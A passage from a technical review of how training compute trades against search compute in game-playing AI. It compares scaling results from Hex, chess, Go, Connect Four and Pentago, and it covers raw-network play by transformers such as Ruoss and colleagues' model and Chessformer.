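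The explanation is less informative about the exchange rate itself. Suppose training divided its effort equally among $D$ positions, and an operation spent on a position in training were worth as much as one spent on it during play. Strength would then depend on the sum $T/D + S$, where $T$ is training compute and $S$ is search compute per position. If training supplied 1% of that sum, ten times the training would supply 10% and save only about a tenth of the search at the same strength. Another tenfold increase would replace the remaining search completely, so the exchange rate would change sharply between the two increases.

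The lines of equal strength in Hex are straight instead, which means that strength depends on a product of the two budgets. More training makes each visit more valuable, as expected when the search relies on the network's priors and values. But neither this account nor Jones's predicts a factor of 15 rather than 3 or 300.

### How far the result extends

Jones measured the compute frontier on seven board sizes but measured the trade between training and search only on 9×9. The trade result therefore lacks the check that made the frontier convincing, which was to fit small boards and predict larger ones. The networks are also tiny and fully connected, with each neuron taking input from every neuron in the previous layer, while networks for chess and Go are far larger and have a different structure. The bug in one of the search constants matters more here than for the frontier, because a search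 that uses its visits badly would gain less from extra visits.

The perfect-play ceiling is a more definite problem, because the trade has to end there. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the exchange rate changes well before that point. They replaced the two straight-line terms with two S-curves:

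$$R = E + \sigma_1(\log T) + \sigma_2(\log n)$$

where $E$ is a constant, $n$ is the number of visits and each $\sigma$ is a fitted S-shaped function. Among weak programs, one order of magnitude of training replaces slightly more than 1.6 orders of search, which is a factor of about 40. Close to perfect play, 1.6 orders of training replace only 1.1 orders of search, or about a factor of 5 for each tenfold increase. Jones's factor of 15 is between the two.

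Villalobos and Atkinson attribute the change to a limit on what larger networks can do by themselves. In their data, a program needs more visits to get past about −500 Elo. At perfect play, the line of equal strength shrinks to a single point, with one minimum amount of training compute and one minimum amount of search compute. Under the two rates, the best training share of a compute budget would be 62% for weak programs and 41% for strong ones. The advice to use similar amounts of compute on each still holds across this range, but the precise figure of 54% does not.

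Network size also complicates the exchange rate, because a larger network needs more compute for both training and search. At a given training budget, a developer can reduce the compute per move by searching fewer nodes, or by training a smaller network on more games so that each node takes less compute. Jones's lines cover both options, since they use the snapshot that needs the least compute, whatever its size.

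Villalobos and Atkinson separated the effect of the number of visits from that of network size by fitting their S-curves only to networks trained under one fixed rule for choosing the network's size. Changing only the number of visits then let them usefully trade training compute for search compute over at most 1.6 orders of magnitude in each budget. When they also varied network size, the range was close to the sum of the ranges from varying each alone. Some of the reduction in search compute in Jones's result therefore comes from smaller networks, and a developer who has already settled on a network should expect a shorter range.

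*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) instead held search compute fixed, in Connect Four. It matched fully trained agents of different sizes against each other and gave the larger ones proportionally fewer visits, so that every agent used the same compute per move. Strength followed a common trend with size until the larger agents departed from it, and a higher budget extended the trend to larger agents. With a large budget, strength followed a power law in size for all but the largest agents. The paper suggests a possible connection to the Hex trade, but the experiment can't give an exchange rate between training and search because every agent trained until it stopped improving, regardless of how much compute that took.

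Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, an essay about language models, cites both Hex studies for the claim that ten times as much inference compute is often worth 0.5 to 1 order of magnitude more training compute. Jones's rate converts to 0.85 orders of magnitude and Villalobos and Atkinson's rate for weak programs to about 0.6, so both fit the claim. But Villalobos and Atkinson's rate near perfect play is about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly a factor of 30, which is above the claimed range.

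## How the rate changes with search size, network size and game

The Hex searches stopped at 512 visits and used tiny, fully connected networks. Braun's chess program uses a network with 6.32 million parameters in 14 convolutional blocks, and Braun tested it over a much wider range, from no search to 100,000 visits a move. Since the network stayed the same, the ratings form a single search curve, like the curve for each snapshot in Hex.

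### Diminishing returns to search in chess

At each search size, Braun had the program play 100 games against each of two versions of Stockfish 13, both limited to a fixed number of positions (nodes) per move. The main rating comes from the match with the more even score. The table also gives the rating from the other match, and lists the raw policy as one visit.

| Visits per move | Main rating (Elo) | Gain per tenfold search | Rating from the other match | Gain per tenfold search |
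|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (raw policy) | 1,658 | – | 1,717 | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 399 | 2,328 | 306 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 2,823 | 495 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 3,068 | 245 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 3,247 | 179 |

Search adds almost 1,600 points in total, but the gain per tenfold increase falls from 469 to 189 and then to 137.

Part of this fall comes from the rating scale. Braun took the opponents' ratings from Meloni's *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes* (2021), which puts Stockfish at 2,220 with 5,000 nodes and 2,470 with 10,000. The program's results at 100 visits imply a gap of about 120 points between those two opponents, not 250. The scale therefore seems stretched at the lower end, which exaggerates the early gains.

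Matches against a shared opponent avoid this problem. The program scored 45% at 1,000 visits and 65% at 10,000 against Stockfish with 50,000 nodes, a gain of 142 points. It scored 52% at 10,000 visits and 70% at 100,000 against Stockfish with 100,000 nodes, a gain of 133. No opponent faced the program at both 100 and 1,000 visits, but Braun tested a fixed network against one opponent in a similar range. The network's score rose from 31.8% at 200 visits to 74.8% at 1,600, or about 360 points per tenfold increase in visits. Search is therefore worth roughly 350 points per tenfold increase at a few hundred visits and about 140 above 1,000.

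The larger searches also explored several branches of the tree at once to keep the graphics processor busy, four at 10,000 visits and sixteen at 100,000. Each branch is chosen without the results of the others, which makes the search slightly worse. Braun estimates the loss at 6.4 points per doubling of parallel branches, with a standard error of 4.7. Correcting for this would add about 13 points to each of the last two gains, far too little to bring them back to 350.

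The returns diminish partly because enlarging the search changes fewer and fewer moves. At 600 visits, the program chose the same move as its 10,000-visit search in 72.4% of positions. A larger search can improve only the remaining moves, and it still relies on the same value network.

Informal tests suggest that the curve eventually becomes almost flat. Cscuile (2018), in *400,000 Nodes Per Move Scaling ID 10480 [Leela's Limit Reached]*, tested a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Above 400,000 nodes a move, each doubling added only 1 to 7 points, or at most 23 per tenfold increase. Stockfish may also level off. *The Stockfish ELO problem* (Schröder, 2022) quotes a forum user who reads Meloni's curve as practically flat beyond 10 million nodes. These are forum posts about old versions, so they are weak evidence for where the leveling begins.

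### From the search slope to the exchange rate

In the Hex fit, the exchange rate was $10^{a/b}$, where $a$ is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in training and $b$ is the Elo gain from a tenfold increase in search. Where $a$ and $b$ vary, the same formula gives a local rate. If $b$ shrinks while $a$ stays the same, each tenfold increase in training replaces more search.

Suppose ten times the training added 300 points at every search size, as the Hex fit implies. On Braun's main ratings, a program could then drop from 1,000 visits to about 230 without losing strength, a factor of 4.4. It could drop from 10,000 visits to 580, a factor of 17, or from 100,000 to 1,400, a factor of 73. The gains from shared opponents would raise the last two factors to 22 and 113. The Hex factor of 15 would hold only in the middle of this range.

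The condition that $a$ stays the same matters because a flattening search curve changes the exchange rate only if the gains from search shrink faster than the gains from training. Frequent draws compress the rating differences between strong chess programs, but they shrink both gains by the same proportion, so $a/b$ stays the same.

Villalobos and Atkinson found such a change at the edge of their Hex data. Once a program searches enough, the lines of equal strength run parallel to the search axis, and more visits no longer reduce the training needed. They counted the trade as useful only while the marginal rate was better than 6 to 1, so the range they report, 1.6 orders of magnitude, depends partly on this cutoff.

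### Training near its plateau

A local exchange rate for Braun's program also requires the value of $a$. That value should come from the late part of the training run, but the gains there are too small to measure.

Braun compared three late versions of the network, each in 100-game matches at two search sizes. From the first version to the last, the rating rose by 16 points at 64 visits and fell by 52 points at 400 visits. The margin of error on each rating is about 50 points.

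A longer series of tests gives a better estimate. Over 9.2 hours of further training, Braun rated the network 28 times with 64-visit searches. The second half of the ratings averaged 3 points higher than the first. If this period began where the 60-hour run ended, the midpoints of the two halves are about 7% apart in training time, and the 3-point gain implies about 100 points per tenfold increase in training. But if each rating is as noisy as a 100-game match, the true figure could be from −500 to +700.

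The same late networks gained about 450 points per tenfold increase in search between 64 and 400 visits. The exchange rate is therefore about 1.7, meaning that the 100 points from more training match the gain from 1.7 times as much search. The upper limit of 700 points gives a rate of about 36. The lower limit is a loss of strength, so the data can't establish that more training would have replaced any search.

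This is also a different quantity from the Hex rate, for which the network could grow with training compute. Training one network for longer shows only what that network can still learn. Braun expects further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds, and suggests trying larger networks and deeper self-play searches next. In one limited attempt, Braun expanded the network to 19 blocks and continued training. The larger network matched the smaller one but did not clearly surpass it.

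The training recipe also affects $a$, because most training compute goes to search and developers can distribute that search in different ways. KataGo, a Go program known for efficient training, uses small searches for most of its self-play moves and large searches for a random minority. The large searches supply the policy targets. Go games are long, so the small searches let the program finish more games and learn from more results.

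Braun tried a similar scheme in chess, with 600 visits on a quarter of the moves and 150 on the rest. The 150-visit moves took 43% of the search compute but supplied no main policy targets. Chess games are shorter and the value network was already learning well, so Braun saw no sign that the additional games made up for the lost targets. A method that makes training compute more productive in Go may therefore waste it in chess. The final program uses the same number of visits for every move at a given stage of training.

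### A smaller network with more visits

A developer can also change the size of the network. Braun used distillation to train small "student" networks on data from the full-size "teacher". The table shows how much worse two early students performed than the teacher.

| Student's parameters | Teacher's visits | Student's visits | What the two have in common | Student's deficit (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
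| 1.33 million | 25 | 25 | Visits | 176 |
| 1.33 million | 25 | 58 | Measured compute | 38 |
| 1.33 million | 250 | 250 | Visits | 258 |
| 0.47 million | 64 | 64 | Visits | 291 |
| 0.47 million | 64 | 186 | Time | 166 |
| 0.47 million | 64 | 850 | Network arithmetic | About 0 |

The smaller student network uses about a thirteenth as much arithmetic per visit as the teacher. With thirteen times as many visits, it played as well as the teacher, so at this level the two networks were equally strong for about the same amount of search arithmetic.

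They were not equally good at larger search sizes. Braun's final student, also with about 0.47 million parameters, reached a rating of 2,697 at 10,000 visits and 2,873 at 100,000. The teacher's main rating at 1,000 visits is 2,925. If the student's curve continued, it would reach that rating at about 200,000 visits, 200 times as many as the teacher used.

That comparison again mixes opponents. The student played both matches against Stockfish with 20,000 nodes. Against the same opponent, the teacher's rating at 1,000 visits is only 2,823, which the student reaches at about 52,000 visits. Depending on the rating used, the student needs 50 to 200 times as many visits as the teacher. Each of its visits takes a thirteenth of the arithmetic, so it needs 4 to 15 times as much search compute.

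Once there is enough search compute, a bigger network therefore makes better use of it. Villalobos and Atkinson found a complementary result in Hex, where larger networks could not reach perfect play without more visits. Near the top of the range, a program needs both a good network and a substantial search.

The student doesn't provide an exchange rate between training and search, because it learned from positions in the teacher's self-play games, and the compute used to generate those games counts toward the training of both networks. Distillation reduced the compute per visit but not the training compute behind the network.

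Arithmetic also doesn't reliably predict running time. In Braun's tests, a 12-block network with 120 channels took 12% less arithmetic than one with 128 channels but evaluated 10% fewer positions per second. The smaller student's thirteenfold advantage in arithmetic shrank to about threefold in running time. The final student would therefore need roughly 18 to 70 times as much search as the teacher if search is measured in time rather than arithmetic.

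Parallel search has the opposite effect. At 1,000 visits a move, a match took about 18 minutes when searching one branch at a time and under 4 minutes when searching four. If the time per visit stays constant as the number of visits grows, going from 1,000 visits with one branch to 10,000 with four only doubles the time per move. The exchange rate could therefore be quite different in seconds than in operations.

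### Network size in Connect Four and Pentago

Braun compared only a few networks. Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros tested the effect of network size more systematically in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players place marbles to make a line of five and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. The networks had layers of 4 to 256 neurons, and every agent used 300 visits a move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago.

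They measured how strength grows with the number of parameters $N$ when training compute is plentiful, and with training compute $C$ when the network has the best size for that compute. Both relationships are power laws in playing strength:

$$\gamma \propto N^{\alpha_N}, \qquad \gamma \propto C^{\alpha_C}$$

Multiplying each exponent by 400 gives Elo points per tenfold increase. The table also includes their less reliable results for Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and the corresponding figures for Hex.

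| Game | Gain per tenfold parameters (Elo) | Gain per tenfold training compute (Elo) | Growth of the best network per tenfold training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 352 | 220 | 4.2 times |
| Pentago | 348 | 220 | 4.3 times |
| Oware | 300 | 148 | 3.1 times |
| Hex | – | 510 | About 7 times (inferred) |

Connect Four and Pentago give nearly the same exponents, although Connect Four has at most 7 moves in a position and Pentago up to 288. To check the ratings, Neumann and Gros built opponents from a perfect Connect Four solver, with varying amounts of randomness in their moves. Rating the agents only against these opponents gave almost the same exponent for network size.

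Training compute adds less than half as much strength in the games Neumann and Gros studied as it does in Hex, which Jones studied. Neumann and Gros don't know why. They suggest that the gap may come from the games or from the networks, since Jones increased both depth and width while they changed only the width.

These figures alone don't determine an exchange rate. As in Hex, the frontier's gain of 220 points includes some benefit from the extra search compute that larger networks use. If a tenfold increase in search compute is worth $b$ points, training alone accounts for $220 - 0.62b$ points of the gain. Connect Four would have the same exchange rate as Hex if $b$ were about 120. If $b$ were 250, as in Hex, ten times the training compute would replace less than half of the search compute.

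The last column of the table follows from the two power laws. If the best network for compute $C$ has $N_{\text{opt}}$ parameters, and its strength grows with size at the same rate as that of fully trained networks, then

$$N_{\text{opt}}^{\alpha_N} \propto C^{\alpha_C} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha_C/\alpha_N}$$

For Connect Four the exponent is $0.55/0.88$, or about 0.62. With ten times the compute, the network should therefore be 4.2 times as large and train on about 2.4 times as many positions. The assumption about growth rates may not hold, because the best agents for a given compute budget stop training well before they converge. But the predicted slope matched the sizes of the best agents in both games.

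The best network size for play also depends on the compute available per move. When Neumann and Gros gave Connect Four agents equal search compute, strength grew much more slowly with network size than when each agent had 300 visits, because the smallest agents got up to a hundred times as many visits as the largest. The largest networks had an advantage only when search compute was high. Braun's results fit this pattern, since the small student kept up with the teacher at 64 teacher visits but fell behind at larger search sizes.

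### Whether AlphaZero's network was too small

Neumann and Gros also compared their formula for the best network size with estimates for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both programs used much smaller networks than the formula gives for their training compute. If the formula applied to them, DeepMind could have produced stronger players from the same training compute by using networks up to 100 times as large. Both programs improved very little late in training, as an undersized network would, which offers some support for this conclusion.

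The comparison extrapolates a long way, from small games to chess, shogi and Go, and it also changes the type of network. A fully connected network uses each weight in one multiplication per evaluation, while a convolutional network like AlphaZero's reuses most of its weights at every point of the board, 64 times in chess and 361 times in Go. AlphaZero's network therefore does around a hundred times more arithmetic per evaluation than its parameter count suggests, and this factor is about the size of the supposed shortfall. Parameters and arithmetic rise together in Neumann and Gros's networks, so their experiments don't show which of the two the formula should use.

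Neumann and Gros point out that a smaller network also takes less compute per evaluation, which matters when a program has limited time for each move. If each evaluation took 100 times as much arithmetic, AlphaZero would get only about 1% as many visits in the same time. DeepMind's network could therefore have been too small to make the best use of training compute and still have been a reasonable choice for a timed match.

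### How often positions occur

In *Scaling Laws*, Neumann and Gros described how strength grows as a power law but did not explain why. In a later paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, they look for the reason in how often each position occurs. Zipf's law, best known from word counts, states that the frequency of the $n$th most common item is proportional to $1/n^\alpha$, often with $\alpha$ close to 1.

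Board games produce this pattern even with random moves. Suppose every position has $k$ legal moves and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After $d$ moves there are $k^d$ possible positions, and each occurs in $1/k^d$ of games. Positions from that stage have ranks of around $k^d$, so the frequency of a position is roughly one over its rank. Real rules and trained players smooth out the steps between stages. In AlphaZero's games, Neumann and Gros measured exponents between about 0.75 and 1.05.

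Michaud and colleagues used Zipf's law to explain the scaling of language models. In their theory, a network learns separate skills, starting with the most frequent, and a larger network can learn more of them. Each additional skill is rarer, so it reduces the average error by less, and the error falls as a power law in network size.

The board-game agents partly follow this theory. Their value networks are most accurate on the most frequent positions, and larger networks are more accurate overall. The higher accuracy on frequent positions is surprising, because these positions come from the opening and are the hardest to solve by search. A conventional solver needs exponentially less time as positions become rarer.

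Neumann and Gros also changed the distribution of positions directly by varying the randomness of the agents' moves in Connect Four. Less randomness made the frequency curve steeper, and strength then grew with network size at a different rate. Over the range they analysed, the agents were equally likely to choose a best move at each level of randomness, so worse play doesn't explain the change. But at the lowest levels, a few repeated games supplied 75% to 90% of all positions, which makes the exponent of the remaining curve hard to interpret.

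The theory does not predict the measured rates. It gives a size exponent of $\alpha - 1$ for the error, which is close to zero or negative for the values of $\alpha$ found in self-play. It also describes average error, which has no simple conversion to Elo. The frequency of positions probably influences how strength scales, but it doesn't yet explain why a tenfold larger network gains 350 Elo points in Connect Four.

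### Games in which larger networks play worse

In Oware and Checkers, strength rises with network size up to a point and then falls. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger, so the original agents had not reached perfect play.

Checkers and Oware players remove pieces until few are left, which means that many different games end in the same small set of positions. In Checkers, there are only 992 ways to place two kings. These endings are among the most frequent positions in training. In Oware, they make up more than 80% of positions beyond a frequency rank of about 100.

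Larger Oware networks were more accurate on late positions but less accurate on early ones. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. Neumann and Gros suggest this is because the correct value of an early position changes as the players improve, whereas the result of a late position is nearly settled. A large network can learn many endings, and it retains them while losing some of what it learned about openings.

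This explanation is still tentative. Removing late positions from the training data did not solve the problem, and the pattern is harder to see in Checkers. In *Scaling Laws*, Neumann and Gros had suggested another cause, that the Oware network takes whole numbers as input rather than zeros and ones. In a separate toy problem with a similar failure, large networks trained normally once each new network had to beat the current one before it could generate games.

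Whatever the cause, the loss is in the positions where search depends most on a good network. Even an unguided search can solve many endings by brute force, but not openings. Beyond the best size, using more compute to train a larger network makes the program weaker at the same number of visits, so it needs more search to play as well.

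## How strong trained networks are without search

Once training has replaced as much search as it can, a program chooses its move from the network alone. In Hex, this limit was a search of one node. The larger networks built for Go and chess show how strong a program can be without search.

### Raw networks in Go

Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero with and without search. They trained a network of 40 convolutional blocks for 40 days on 29 million games of self-play, then entered it in a tournament against earlier Go programs. The program was rated 5,185 with search at five seconds a move, and 3,055 when it played from the raw policy without search.

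A gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to 1, which is too lopsided to measure through direct play, so the figure is based on results against programs of intermediate strength, as the lowest Hex ratings are. But the raw policy was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and the Elo formula gives it an expected score of about 37% against that version. AlphaGo Fan ran its search on 176 graphics processors, and two years later a better network played nearly as well using a single evaluation per move.

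The open-source program KataGo shows a similar pattern. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) places KataGo's latest network at the time, without search, at about 2,738 on a public rating list of Go players, the level of a weak professional. A search of eight visits per move adds about 325 points, and one of 512 visits adds 1,762, which puts the program more than 600 points above the top player on the list. Between 8 and 512 visits, a tenfold increase in search adds about 800 points on average, compared with 250 in the Hex fit. These gains come from games among KataGo's own networks, so the estimate assumes that strength is transitive and could be well off for human opponents.

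### A chess network trained on Stockfish's evaluations

Engine developers usually keep their networks small enough to run many times per move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) dropped that constraint in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* to see how much of a search they could distill into a network. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each an estimate of the chance of winning after a move. The labelling would have taken 24 years on one processor.

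They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, with up to 270 million parameters. The network takes a position and a move, written as text, and gives a probability for each of 128 equal intervals of winning chance. Averaging over the intervals gives an estimated value $\hat{Q}_\theta(s,a)$, and the program plays

$$\hat{a}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A(s)} \hat{Q}_\theta(s,a)$$

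The network evaluates each legal move once, which takes about 30 evaluations in a typical position. Memorization cannot explain the results, since only 14.7% of the positions in the test games also occurred in training, and most of those were from the opening.

Ruoss and colleagues compared their networks with AlphaZero, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish in a tournament of 400 games per pair. In the table, "value lookup" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and plays the move that leaves the opponent in the worst position. The last column gives the share of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in which the program found every move of the solution.

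| Player | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Raw policy | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero | Value lookup | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 visits | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Raw policy | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Value lookup | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 visits | 2,858 | 99.6% |
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | Action values | 2,025 | 88.9% |
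| Transformer, 136 million parameters | Action values | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | Action values | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish 16 (the teacher) | 50 ms per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 s per position | 2,935 | 100.0% |

The largest transformer is 412 points below its teacher, so it would score less than 9% against it. A larger network might close some of the gap, but the gains were already shrinking. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, and doubling to 270 million added 40. If every further doubling also added 40, matching the teacher would take about ten more, or over 300 billion parameters. That projection is very loose, because the 40-point gain has a margin of error of about 20. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether scale would be enough. With the parameter count fixed, puzzle accuracy peaked at 16 layers and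 was slightly lower at 32.

Leela's results are the clearer case of training replacing search. Its value lookup comes within 52 rating points of AlphaZero using 400 search visits, and its raw policy comes within 178. These results don't show how much training compute replaces a given amount of search compute, because Leela's developers had not published that network's training details.

The stronger network, Leela's, also gains less from search. A search of 400 visits adds 693 points to AlphaZero's raw policy and 566 to Leela's. Braun's chess network, whose raw policy rated 1,658 on another scale, gained about 800 from only 100 visits. Ruoss and colleagues warn against reading too much into comparisons between programs, since they differ in training method and input. The transformers, for instance, get only the current position, while the other programs get the whole game.

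### Whether a one-move lookup is a search

Ruoss and colleagues say their transformers play without explicit search. The essay *Contra Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* objects that looking one move ahead and comparing the resulting values is "technically a search process".

The essay is partly right under the definition of direct optimization given earlier, because the program compares every option against an objective when the position arrives. But the objective is itself an amortized answer, and the number of evaluations can depend on a detail of the network's design. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) describes QZero, a Go program that follows the same rule as the transformer, playing the move with the highest estimated value. QZero's network outputs the values of all moves at once, so it needs only one evaluation.

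A system can also search without building a tree. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) tested a method that plays out continuations and adjusts its move probabilities as it goes, without storing a tree. With 800 iterations per move, it was clearly stronger than the raw network and, on average, only about 20 Elo weaker than MCTS.

A one-move lookup doesn't consider the opponent's reply, so it would wrongly choose the pawn-winning move in the earlier worked example. It also never returns to a move to check its first estimate. It makes most sense to count it as the smallest kind of search, which requires one evaluation per legal move.

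The lookup also uses that compute inefficiently. With 30 legal moves, it takes 30 times as many evaluations as the raw policy and adds 215 points for AlphaZero and 126 for Leela, or 146 and 85 points per tenfold increase in evaluations. Going from 30 evaluations to a 400-visit tree search adds 478 and 440 points, or roughly 400 per tenfold increase. The lookup ignores the policy network and gives absurd moves as many evaluations as promising ones.

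Stockfish's two rows show the same effect. Stockfish plays 224 points better with 1.5 seconds for the whole position, which it can concentrate on the better moves, than with 50 milliseconds for each of 30 moves, although the total time is the same.

The transformer also had some help from Stockfish's search. In overwhelmingly winning positions, many moves score close to 100%, and the program sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. So when its top five moves all scored above 99%, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm that the position was won and choose among the five. This rule affects only games that are nearly over, but it means the program did not convert all of its wins by itself.

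### A better network against more evaluations

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces a transformer built around the geometry of the chessboard. The network processes the 64 squares as separate units and learns how strongly to connect each pair in a given position. Ruoss and colleagues' network takes the board as a line of characters, which places opposite corners farthest apart even though a bishop can move between them.

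Monroe and colleagues trained a version with 191 million parameters on games that Leela Chess Zero played against itself with 600 visits per move. As in AlphaZero, the policy learned from the search and the value from the game results. They repeated Ruoss and colleagues' tournament with 200 games per pair and fixed the 270-million-parameter transformer's rating at its earlier 2,299.

| Network | How it chooses a move | Elo | Compute per move (billion FLOPs) |
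|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Raw policy | 2,374 | 7.6 |
| Chessformer, 191 million parameters | Value lookup | 2,466 | 152 |
| Older convolutional Leela network, 195 million | Raw policy | 2,096 | 12.5 |
| Older convolutional Leela network, 195 million | Value lookup | 2,168 | 249 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer, 270 million | Action values | 2,299 | 427 |

The lookup figures assume 20 legal moves, which Monroe and colleagues call conservative. On that assumption, 20 times the search compute adds 92 points to Chessformer, give or take about 50. Replacing the older network with Chessformer adds 278 points to the raw policy and uses 39% less compute per move. Chessformer's raw policy also beats Ruoss and colleagues' transformer by 75 points with 1/56 of the compute.

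If every 92 points took 20 times the compute, closing the 278-point gap to the better network would take about 8,000 times the compute. That overstates the better network's advantage, because a lookup has nothing left to evaluate after one pass over the legal moves, while a tree search uses extra evaluations much better. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 visits added 566 points to Leela's rating. If that gain grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits, about 20 visits would add 278 points.

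These figures still don't give an exchange rate like the one for Hex, because the 278 points don't come from a known increase in training compute. The networks differ in design, training data and length of training. Some of the gain certainly comes from design. In a controlled test with networks of about 4 million parameters, the new way of connecting squares added 83 Elo over the simplest alternative, with 9% more compute per evaluation and the same number of training steps.

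The size of Chessformer's lead also depends on which older network it is compared with. Ruoss and colleagues tested a different convolutional network from Leela, whose raw policy rated 2,292. Chessformer rates only 82 points higher than that network, and the ratings are roughly comparable because both tournaments use the same reference player.

Monroe and colleagues then put both networks into the full Leela engine and played 2,000 games at each of three time limits. With the older network, the engine made about 160,000 visits per game at the shortest limit and about 640,000 at the longest. Chessformer outperformed the older network by 112, 111 and 105 Elo (each ±7). Its 278-point advantage without search therefore shrinks to about 110 points with thousands of visits per move.

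Some of this comes from the rating scale, since about half of the games were draws. Search can also correct mistakes that a raw policy would make. But gaining 110 points at this level still takes a lot of search. At Braun's rate of about 140 points per tenfold increase in visits above 1,000, it would take six times as many visits. Braun's engine is much weaker than Leela, so this is only a rough guide.

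### Ratings against humans and against engines

Ruoss and colleagues also had their largest transformer play blitz, a fast form of chess, on Lichess. It reached a rating of 2,895 against humans and 2,299 against other programs. They used the rating against programs to set the scale for the tournament. Using the human rating instead would have raised every player's tournament rating by 596 points without affecting the comparisons of training and search.

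The network was the same in both cases, and Ruoss and colleagues give three possible reasons for the gap:

- Humans tend to resign lost positions. Programs play on, which gives the transformer more chances to spoil a win.
- Most humans on Lichess rarely play programs, so few games connect the two groups and their rating scales can drift apart.
- The transformer makes occasional tactical mistakes, and programs may punish them more reliably than humans do.

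If the scales have drifted, part of the gap is an artefact. Resignations and unpunished mistakes would instead cause real differences in the network's results against the two groups, and no single rating could predict both. Ruoss and colleagues did not try to separate the explanations.

The network is called grandmaster-level because of its 2,895 rating. *Contra Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* concedes that a human below grandmaster strength could hardly reach such a rating. But the International Chess Federation awards the title for slow games played in person. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) argue that the label goes beyond the evidence, and they use "master" instead. They point out that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and that nobody has tested one of these networks in slow games. Apart from blitz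 on Lichess, the only reported games against a human are five exhibition games against a player rated 2,100.

The time limit matters more here than it would between two humans. A person can calculate much further in two hours than in three minutes, while the transformer evaluates each move once and does not benefit from more time. In blitz, its human opponents have little time to search. Ruoss and colleagues limit the claim to human opponents, and add that someone who played the network repeatedly might find weaknesses, because its play is almost deterministic.

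The transformer may not have been the strongest network without search. A commenter on the forum post *Skepticism About DeepMind's Grandmaster-Level Chess* noted that Leela's developers regularly claimed grandmaster strength for their own raw policies. In the tournament, Leela's value lookup finished 119 points above the transformer.

Go ratings have the same problem. The QZero paper reports a rating of 2,000 to 2,100 for its raw network and compares it with 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's raw network. The first rating comes from an online platform and the second from DeepMind's internal tournament, so the gap of about 1,000 points has no clear meaning.

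### Training a network to play alone

All of the chess networks above learned from a search, either MCTS or Stockfish's. Miłosz and colleagues argue, for two reasons, that imitating MCTS is a poor way to train a network to play without search.

The training target is one limit on how well a policy network plays without search. The network is trained to match the share of visits that MCTS gives each move, which is only a noisy guide to which move gives the best chance of winning when no search will follow. MCTS spreads its visits over several reasonable moves, and a policy that does the same is useful as a prior because the search can then sort out the candidates. But a raw policy plays its top choice, so a small error in the order of two moves can lose a game.

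The training positions also differ from the ones a raw policy reaches. The training games come from a player with search. A raw policy plays worse, and it has had less training on the positions that its own mistakes lead to.

Miłosz and colleagues therefore took the released Chessformer network and continued its training on games in which it played itself without search. Let $v(s)$ be the network's estimate of the expected score for the player to move, from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. After a move $a$ from $s$ to $s'$, the program computes

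$$A(s,a) = \big(1 - v(s')\big) - v(s)$$

The first term is $1 - v(s')$ because the opponent moves next. If the expected score was 0.50 before the move and the opponent's is 0.42 after it, then $A$ is $0.58 - 0.50 = 0.08$, and training makes the move more likely. The loss for the new policy $p$ is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a) \log p(a \mid s)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m p_0(m \mid s)\,\big(\log p_0(m \mid s) - \log p(m \mid s)\big)\Big]$$

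where $p_0$ is the original network's policy, the sum runs over all legal moves $m$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the weight of the second term. The second term grows large if the new policy gives almost no probability to a move that the original considered promising. It keeps the program trying several good moves, because a policy that always plays the same move gets no information about the others. Without this penalty, the network ended up giving 99.9% of its probability to a single sequence of four opening moves.

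The gain in strength was small. After 2,000 training steps, each on 1,024 positions, the best version rated 16.6 Elo above the original, plus or minus 8.3. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. Reversing the direction of the penalty gave almost the same gain, 16.2. Miłosz and colleagues caution that 16.6 is the best result from many settings they tried, so luck probably inflates it. Even without adjusting for that, the gain is less than a fifth of what the one-move lookup added to the same network.

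Puzzle accuracy improved more clearly. On a new set of 100,000 puzzles, the original network solved 93.85% and the best version solved 94.72%. However, puzzle accuracy was an unreliable guide to playing strength. One variant replaced the penalty with the usual method of encouraging exploration, a bonus for spreading probability over all legal moves. With suitable settings, it solved 94.90%, the most of any self-play version, but its rating was 5.8 points below the original's, which is no measurable change.

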